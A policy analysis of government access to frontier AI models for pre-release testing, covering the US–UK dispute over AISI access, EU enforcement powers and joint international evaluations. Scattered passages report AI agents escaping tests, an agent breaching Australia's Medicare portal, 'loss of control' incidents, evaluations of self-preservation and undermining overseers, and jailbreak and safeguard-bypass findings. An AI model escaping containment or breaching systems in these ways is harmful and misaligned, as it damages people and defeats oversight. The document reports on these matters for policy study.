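An Australian reporting law would have to bind American companies, and a dispute in September 2026 showed how far Washington can influence what those companies share with an ally. Britain's AISI regularly tests frontier models before release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. Washington reportedly dropped the request in October. Britain could lobby against the request but had no legal means of overturning it.

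### The dispute over British access

Earlier in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Mint, which summarised Politico's report, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. De Zoete also told the committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

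A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Securing American systems first makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who hasn't yet fixed their software. The claim about past policy is harder to judge, because AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits it only if US agencies had tested Astra first, and it isn't publicly known whether they had.

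The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". The US had asked only to test models first, but that can use up most of the time before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to release it on 5 October. If US agencies test it for 30 days, AISI has four days left.

Much of the story relies on unnamed sources. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not said so.

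| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, in a letter to Parliament |
| The White House asked the companies to withhold new models | Politico's unnamed sources and an unnamed British official |
| It wanted to secure US systems first | One unnamed US official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Nobody on the record |
| Washington dropped the request | The Telegraph, followed by a British minister's statement that Britain has access |

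The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. Neither the Trump administration nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had worked with Washington "to retain access", without acknowledging that Britain had lost it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

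*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer, since AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1.

Results that AISI published on 1 December show why Britain wants this access. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, to test models on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations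 to revisit their risk assessments.

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation for such tests even after release. It is unclear whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Both successful models came from OpenAI, so the results do not show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its models. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the same network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

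### Why did Britain have no remedy?

AISI is part of a government department and has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would require legislation. Developers benefit from sharing their models, since AISI's early tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. But this mutual benefit gives AISI no claim against a developer that decides to stop sharing, or whose government makes it stop.

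Two years earlier, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had signed non-binding agreements that first gave it early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). It planned to work with its British counterpart on its feedback to the two companies. Britain had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release.

Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. This would give AISI a firmer claim to models that developers want to sell there, but it would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to US organisations. The law could also conflict with another government's ban on handing over a model. The company would probably obey the government that has power over its offices and staff.

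Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow and to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This would keep AISI useful if developers denied it access again, but it would not give Britain a way to learn what an unreleased model can do.

### American requests and American orders

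The US framework for testing models is also voluntary, but the government has other powers over the companies that join it. The framework comes from a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order directs the National Security Agency and other bodies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".

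Developers can then ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A draft of the order had proposed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

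The 30-day period may explain the September request. It comes before release to other trusted partners, so the order lets the US government see a model before they do. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, the order puts American testing before British testing. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* instead describes the rule as a request to submit models 30 days before release. Under that version, AISI could test at the same time as the US government.

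Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the detailed rules, because they were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A White House official said the government had completed them by the August deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has separate agreements with five developers for early access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated deals from 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says these agreements cover every major American developer, although Meta is not among the five. It also says that CAISI has no permanent legal standing,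 which leaves CAISI legally no better protected than AISI.

The American government also had a much stronger power, export control. It had briefly used this to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models, as Bloomberg's reports on the British dispute mention. The directive covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert records that Anthropic announced it on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, and that the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June.

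A US official confirmed the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic responded to the directive by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

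Later in June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an unnamed official who later said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But two people told CNBC that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of early customers, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

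Both accounts could be accurate. The order gives the government no power to license models, but a company that has just seen a competitor receive an export ban has a strong reason to accept a request. AISI could offer expertise in return for access, but it could not make a comparable threat.

### The EU's powers over foreign companies

The EU relies less on goodwill, since its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's technical documents and answers the AI Office's requests. This gives the AI Office a contact within its jurisdiction even if the developer has no staff there. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from appointing a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

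The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and, for serious failings, fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

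Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That may overstate the Commission's power, because the EU AI Act excludes pre-market testing. Models already on the market when the Act's duties for models began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

So far the Commission has used only its power to ask questions.

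| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August | Developers of some of the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release |
| August | More than 30 companies | Copyright and missing summaries of training data |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | How many incidents had occurred, with which models, and which took place in Europe |

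Sources differ on the exact date in August. Mondaq gives 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely because it was a Monday, while 29 August was a Saturday. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

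The November questions show how much the Commission still depends on what developers know. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Even under a legal demand, a developer cannot hand over a record of an incident it has not yet found.

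On 2 December the Commission sent further requests, this time to Google, Apple and Meta, about apps that make fake nude images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it sent them under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, so they were not a use of its powers over models.

By early December, the Commission had announced no model evaluation, market restriction or fine under the new powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and can lead to investigations. But AISI had already published detailed evidence of what two frontier models could do to a defended network, although it had no power to demand access to either. The EU has that power but has not yet shown that it can use it to learn as much.

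### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A law tied to a market applies only once a company offers its model there. The EU would have had the same difficulty as Britain with Mythos 5.1 for as long as Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. A model that a developer uses only for its own work is even harder for such a law to cover, although it can be just as capable and can do harm over the internet.

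The Commission's November questions test this limit because they concern agents that escaped from tests. The companies had already sent some incident reports, so they seem to accept at least part of the Commission's role. It is uncertain whether the Commission could compel answers about a model that never left the laboratory.

Authorities where the developer is based have stronger legal powers than foreign regulators. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A California court can order a company in the state to produce documents and witnesses, while a foreign regulator would usually need help from American courts.

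OpenAI has since given four outside evaluators access to some of its internal systems. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study selected models, including some unreleased ones, to see whether they could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and a foreign government has no right to see anything they leave out of their public reports.

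Market powers also don't protect a country from models that cause damage there without being used there. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running at OpenAI, so banning the model from sale in Australia would not have prevented the breach. Deliberate attackers can work from abroad too. According to The Jakarta Post, separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

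A government can at least repair its own systems without anyone's permission. Narayan said two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Early access to powerful models helps with this work, because a government that receives a model only after its release has to look for flaws at the same time as attackers.

### Models that anyone can download

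Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can test the model without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities matched those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model in September will be available to download between the following January and April.

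Open weights give a government access to a foreign-built model but make its authority over the model much weaker. The EU's rules cover open models with systemic risk, and the Commission could fine the developer or restrict the model's sale. But it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, and a developer with no business in Europe might ignore the fine.

White House officials told companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the government would review only closed models under the American framework, according to unnamed people cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the exemption applies to open-weight models made by American companies. Meta and Nvidia develop such models (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before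 release*, 2026). Because the rules are secret, nobody outside the process can check the exemption or the reasons for it.

There is a reasonable case for exempting open models from vetting. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes them as the cheaper products, and AISI's results suggest that they trail the best closed models. A government that tests closed models first therefore gets several months' warning of what open models will be able to do.

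But the warning is useful only if the government can act on it. In June, Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 for every customer once the government objected. Nobody can switch off an open model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, so the last chance to prevent harm from it comes before release. A review that covers only closed models therefore leaves out the models that can't be withdrawn after release.

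### Countries with little to bargain with

Britain regained access with the help of the world's best-funded AI testing institute, a minister's lobbying and, by Narayan's account, a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. Few other countries could do the same. A small country could pass a law like the EU's, but a developer might leave its market rather than comply.

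Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion earns a fifth of it, €4 billion a year, in the EU. The maximum fine of €600 million would equal less than two months of its EU sales, so it has good reason to stay and comply. If it earns 0.1 per cent of its turnover, €20 million a year, in a small country, the same fine would equal 30 years of sales there. The company would therefore probably leave before the authority could fine it, and the country's residents would lose the product without gaining any oversight.

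A small country may still benefit from the EU's rules if a developer makes a change for Europe and applies it everywhere. But the country has no say in what those changes are. A developer could correct its model for European borrowers and still leave the bank in country C refusing loans to seasonal workers.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants one set of global principles and standards for AI, and has promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 next year. Common standards could give small countries protections they could not get alone. But most of the leading developers are American, and Donald Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

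## What have joint evaluations between labs and between governments shown?

Some governments have been testing models together since 2024, though they do not yet have the common standards that Burnham wants. In a joint evaluation, two or more bodies test the same model side by side or by a method they have agreed on. Most of this work takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, a British press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced the new name and Britain's appointment as coordinator.

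Britain and the United States had started earlier. In 2024, AISI reported that it had signed a memorandum with its American counterpart and begun joint testing. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The Network's exercises have since involved more countries, but mostly with models that were already publicly available.

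### How institutes test a model together

The Network's third exercise, in July 2025, is the best example of the procedure. Nine members tested whether AI agents would leak private information, help with fraud or carry out hacking tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the leak and fraud tests, the members first chose two models and collected tasks, mostly from public test sets. Some tasks were questions for chatbots, so the members rewrote them as instructions for an agent. They also built imitation tools that let an agent appear to search a website or send money without any real effect.

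Translation took more work than it would for a chatbot. Each language needed 156 tasks and 132 tools. Because the tools were computer code, the members had to decide which parts a local programmer would write in that language. For Farsi, the Canadian team kept the tool names in English, as Farsi-speaking programmers do, but translated the tools' input and output text.

Singapore then ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot, and sent the results to the other members with grading instructions and a score calculator. Two other AI models graded every run. People who knew the languages also graded the runs, on separate sheets that left out the AI grades, because members had complained after the previous exercise that seeing those grades could influence human graders.

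Finally, the members compared results, discussed borderline cases and wrote a joint report, agreeing not to name the models. The previous exercise's report had named both models but not revealed which one got which score. The members say they wanted to improve testing methods more than to rate particular models, but the anonymity also prevents buyers and regulators from using the scores to judge a product.

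### Three exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the pilot included results in Swahili and Yoruba, with no documented African role in the analysis.

A second and a third exercise, both larger, followed in 2025. The second tested whether chatbots' safeguards work in ten languages and also had a cybersecurity part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the second exercise, lists nine participants, without the United States. Adan and colleagues count the United States in the second exercise but record it as absent from the third. The third exercise still used an American version of one of its hacking tests.

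| | Second exercise, chatbots | Third exercise, leaks and fraud | Third exercise, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Led by | Singapore | Singapore | Britain |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One closed, one open, both unnamed | Two open, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not a comparison of languages |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 per language | 119, with 10 attempts at each |
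| Main result | On average, 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | On average, 46% and 23% of runs passed | The choice of test mattered more than any setting |
| Judge models disagreed with people | In up to 18.9% of cases | In 15–41% of cases, depending on judge and language | Not measured |

In the second exercise, safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, however, one model scored about 14 per cent lower in English than in its best other language.

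Seah and colleagues suggest that the third exercise's lower scores may show that agents are less safe than chatbots, but they are cautious because the models and tasks had also changed. The scores also make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused a harmless request or could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. A pass rate of 46 per cent therefore does not mean that the agent behaved dangerously the other 54 per cent of the time.

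The Canadian team found the opposite problem in Farsi, where the open model scored 8 points higher than in English on the tasks about private information. The team thinks this happened because the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, not because it was better at recognising them. If so, the model could become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language, and a tester who saw only the score would have no warning.

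In the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia varied one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, added almost no successes. The models were weak by today's standards, and Seah and colleagues warn that a more capable model might make better use of a higher limit.

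### Why the results disagreed

Much of the disagreement came from the judge models. In the second exercise, a model was asked whether a lock of hair from a named man, whose address was also given, could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended taking legal advice. The judge model accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it helped someone test another person's DNA. Vij and colleagues found that disagreements most often arose this way, when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information and the judge model detected only the warning.

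In the third exercise, the judges sometimes misunderstood the task. One classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The members had asked the judges to decide whether each request was malicious, although the members already knew the answer. France tried a version without this question, which seems sensible because it removes one opportunity for error.

An invented example shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Suppose human graders pass 72 of 156 runs, or 46 per cent. A judge model grades 56 of the runs differently, passing 45 that the humans failed and failing 11 that they passed. Its total would be 106 passes, or 68 per cent, making the agent look 22 points safer. By comparison, the closed model's actual scores in English and Farsi differed by about 10 points.

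The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and one judge officially supported only English. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the grading tools. They accept that they cannot tell from their records whether this division of work caused the errors.

Differences in law and culture also caused disagreements. Canadian graders assessed Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. Elsewhere, translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool stopped working.

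Some differences may be due to chance. The leak and fraud results come from one run per model and language. If the 156 tasks are treated as a random sample, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. In the easier set of 79 hacking tasks, one model solved 39 in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 45. Repeating each task five times reduced the uncertainty, but increasing that to ten helped little.

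The joint report also contains inconsistencies. The Canadian chapter gives the closed model's English pass rate as 57.1 per cent, while the French chapter gives 60. In the hacking section, the analysis finds that a more random setting made model E worse and had little effect on model F, but the summary reverses the two models. The summary is probably wrong, since several parts of the analysis agree with one another. These mistakes are small, but a reader who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

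### Who ran the models

A member can take part in a joint evaluation without running the model. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published exercises and recorded what each member did. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia also ran tests in both of the 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third exercise. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

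Kenya's contribution grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its institute graded and analysed the Swahili answers. In the third, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. The exercise therefore covered risks that mattered to Kenya, but it did not show that Kenya could repeat the test on a later model.

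Adan and colleagues call this a control gap and argue that access to resources will not close it if someone else still sets the terms. Canada complicates their argument a little, because it is a rich country with a strong AI research community and it did much the same work as Kenya. The published records do not show whether either country wanted to run the models. Canada may have preferred to contribute linguists, since dividing the work is one advantage of a joint exercise.

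By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise after the third. The Network has spent most of its effort since then on written guidance.

### The guidance of July 2026

In February 2026, the Network (NAAIMES) published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. NIST announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Network's first full guidance document followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software grade the answers.

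Its main rule on comparability treats grading and prompting differently. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers by the same criteria. To find out the best each model can do, they may word the questions differently for each one, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. To find out how a particular prompt works, they should use the same wording for every model.

An evaluator who keeps rewording the prompts until the score improves may end up with prompts that work only on the questions used to test them. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the test questions into separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to try things out, 150 to improve the prompts and 45 only for the final score.

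NAAIMES also asks evaluators to keep complete records of each run, including the model's version, the settings and the company that hosted it. Companies can run the same model in different ways, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save money, so two institutes could get different scores for what they believe is the same model. Comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores can reveal the problem.

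Several of these recommendations address faults that the exercises exposed: evaluators should check judge models against human graders, run each question more than once and read the transcripts of failed runs. But the document does not cover tests of safeguards, the subject of the second exercise, or tests of agents, the subject of the third, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

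The guidance recommends cutting off internet access where a test doesn't need it, mainly to stop models from looking up the answers. It refers readers to other documents for how to set up sealed test environments. Leaving this out was unfortunate in the month when AISI's models acted against real people and organisations and the Irregular breaches came to light. The Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

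### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint evaluation by two competing developers. In early summer 2025, each company ran its in-house tests on the other's public models, with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. Both companies published their findings on 27 August.

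Anthropic tested whether models flattered users, reported wrongdoing, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine the people checking them. No model appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

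Accounts differ about a fourth model, o4-mini. Techzine groups it with the more cooperative models. VentureBeat lists it with o3 and Claude 4 as a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before answering. It reports that both companies found such models resistant to jailbreaks. Both accounts could be correct, because a model may resist jailbreaks but still comply with a harmful request made directly.

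The exchange had an advantage over most outside testing because each company had skilled staff, its own unpublished tests and a commercial reason to find faults in a rival's product. OpenAI (2025) argued that the exchange would help ensure models continue to face new and difficult scenarios. A company would probably find a weakness harder to dismiss after a competitor had published it.

But neither company tested the other's unreleased models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. The companies also used different tests, so Anthropic's results for o3 cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's results for Claude. Both called the exercise a pilot, which did not commit them to a second round, so a company that did badly would be free to decline to take part again.

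### What the current agreements promise

Governments have promised closer cooperation in several agreements, which cover different kinds of sharing. Sharing methods helps two bodies test in the same way, and sharing results lets one read what the other found. Only shared access lets both run the model and look for problems the other may have missed.

CAISI's agreements with the five developers mainly concern access to their models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they cover testing both before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other US agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Classified testing suits national security work, but it may prevent foreign institutes from ever seeing some of the results.

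Microsoft made agreements with both CAISI and AISI. It will work with CAISI to develop common test data and procedures, and with AISI to study dangerous abilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* opens by saying that Google and xAI are also giving their models to both institutes, but later describes a British agreement only for Microsoft.

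Britain's agreements with other governments promise less access. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia, which was setting up its own AI Safety Institute. The two countries will share what they learn about models' abilities, do joint research and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises work on common standards, regular exchanges about testing methods and more information sharing, including through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It promises only to explore coordinated evaluations.

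| Agreement | Methods | Results | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and five developers | Yes, including joint work with Microsoft | Several US agencies can take part in the tests | Yes, before and after release |
| AISI and Microsoft | Yes, through joint research | Microsoft plans to share what it learns | Yes, according to ITPro |
| Britain and Australia | Yes, through joint research | Findings about abilities and risks | None mentioned |
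| Britain and Canada | Yes, including work on standards | Information about abilities and risks | None mentioned |

The two agreements between governments could hardly promise much more, because AISI cannot give Canada or Australia an American developer's unreleased model unless the developer agrees. AISI could share its findings, but that may also depend on what it has promised the developer. Staff exchanges might help, since a Canadian working at AISI could learn how to test a frontier model before Canada has access to one.

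### Releases, access and the participants' case

Joint testing does not yet seem to have changed a decision to release a model. The Network's second exercise and the tests between OpenAI and Anthropic used models that were already public, so they came too late to affect their release. CAISI tests some models before release, so its results could affect the decision, but we cannot tell from the number of tests it has completed whether any developer delayed or changed a model as a result.

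There is also no clear case of an exercise giving a country access to a model it had lacked. Anyone could download the two models in the second exercise and the two in the hacking tests. Britain and the United States are both members of the Network, but membership did not entitle Britain to access Mythos 5.1.

The participants do not claim to have achieved either of these things. AISI argues that the Network is useful because agreement among leading institutes makes evaluations easier to compare, which helps governments and businesses decide whether to trust a model. Vij and colleagues add that detailed notes on failures in ten languages are useful to developers, who often concentrate on English. Microsoft argues that testing for national security risks has to involve governments because they have expertise that companies lack.

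The argument about languages has the best evidence. Few institutes could find people to grade answers in Farsi, Korean, Swahili and Telugu, and several of the most useful findings depended on them. Without a Farsi speaker, testers could have mistaken the open model's higher score for better safety. The Canadian graders also caught an invalid copyright question that would otherwise have counted as a fair test.

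The evidence for better comparability is more limited. The exercises revealed many reasons why two testers might get different results, and the members corrected some of them from one round to the next. These corrections don't establish whether the July guidance makes results agree. Institutes could test that by following the guidance independently on the same model and comparing their scores. Australia and Japan did something similar in the second exercise, when they repeated Singapore's tests in Mandarin and Japanese with slightly different hosting. A larger trial of this kind would be better evidence than the members' agreement on a text.

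Adan and colleagues want every participant in future exercises to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish. For an open model, this mainly requires money and computers. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing capacity of its own. For an unreleased model, it would also need the developer's permission, which the other members of the Network cannot give.

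## When can one authority rely on another's tests?

A country that cannot test an unreleased model could still use another country's results. Under mutual recognition, authorities accept each other's test results or certificates, so a product that passes in one country needs no second test in another. If ten countries tested the same model one after another, and each test cost €1 million and took 30 days, the tests would cost €10 million and take ten months in total. With mutual recognition, the first country's test would be enough. The developer would hand out fewer copies of the model without its safeguards, and countries with no testing staff would get results they could not have produced. Each country would also not have to spend months building a test network like AISI's.

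Governments do not yet seem to have such an arrangement for frontier models. Britain and Canada are working on interoperable standards, but the Cabinet Office describes the aim as recognizing good security practices, not test results.

### What a second test is worth

Suppose a test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models. If a second authority accepts the result without testing, the same 20 per cent get through. If it runs its own test, which also misses 20 per cent, the outcome depends on how often the two tests miss the same models. Where *m* is the miss rate of each test and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share of dangerous models that both miss is

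m² + r × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that the tests' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same models.

| What the second authority does | Calculation | Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first result | 0.20 | 20 |
| Tests again, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12 | 12 |
| Tests again, errors independent | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 | 4 |

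In a hypothetical case where one test misses 20 dangerous models, an independent second test catches 16 of them, while a second test correlated with the first catches only eight. Nobody knows the real miss rate, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous models to check a test against.

Testing twice also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models and the errors are independent, almost 10 per cent of safe models will fail at least one test. A second test is therefore most useful where a missed danger would do much more harm than a delay.

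In practice the errors are likely to correlate, because authorities borrow each other's questions, prompts and grading software. Two institutes that used the same judge model, for example, would tend to overlook the same harmful answers. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they make a second test less useful. If a second authority's errors would correlate with the first's at 0.5, it could do as well by helping the first cut its miss rate from 20 to 12 per cent, and then accepting the result, as by running its own test.

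### Common Criteria and the limit on recognition

Governments have recognised each other's security tests of IT products for more than 25 years. Common Criteria is an international standard for testing products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer hires a laboratory to test its product, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Countries that belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, but only up to a set level.

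The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. They measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. At EAL2 the laboratory tests the product and reads a basic description of its design. At EAL4 it also examines source code, and EAL7 requires mathematical proofs about the design.

Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. In September 2012, their management committee proposed lowering the limit to EAL2 for any product tested without a shared profile, an agreed set of security requirements and tests for one type of product. According to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*, all member nations supported shared profiles, but two disagreed with the EAL2 limit. The members adopted the lower limit in 2014.

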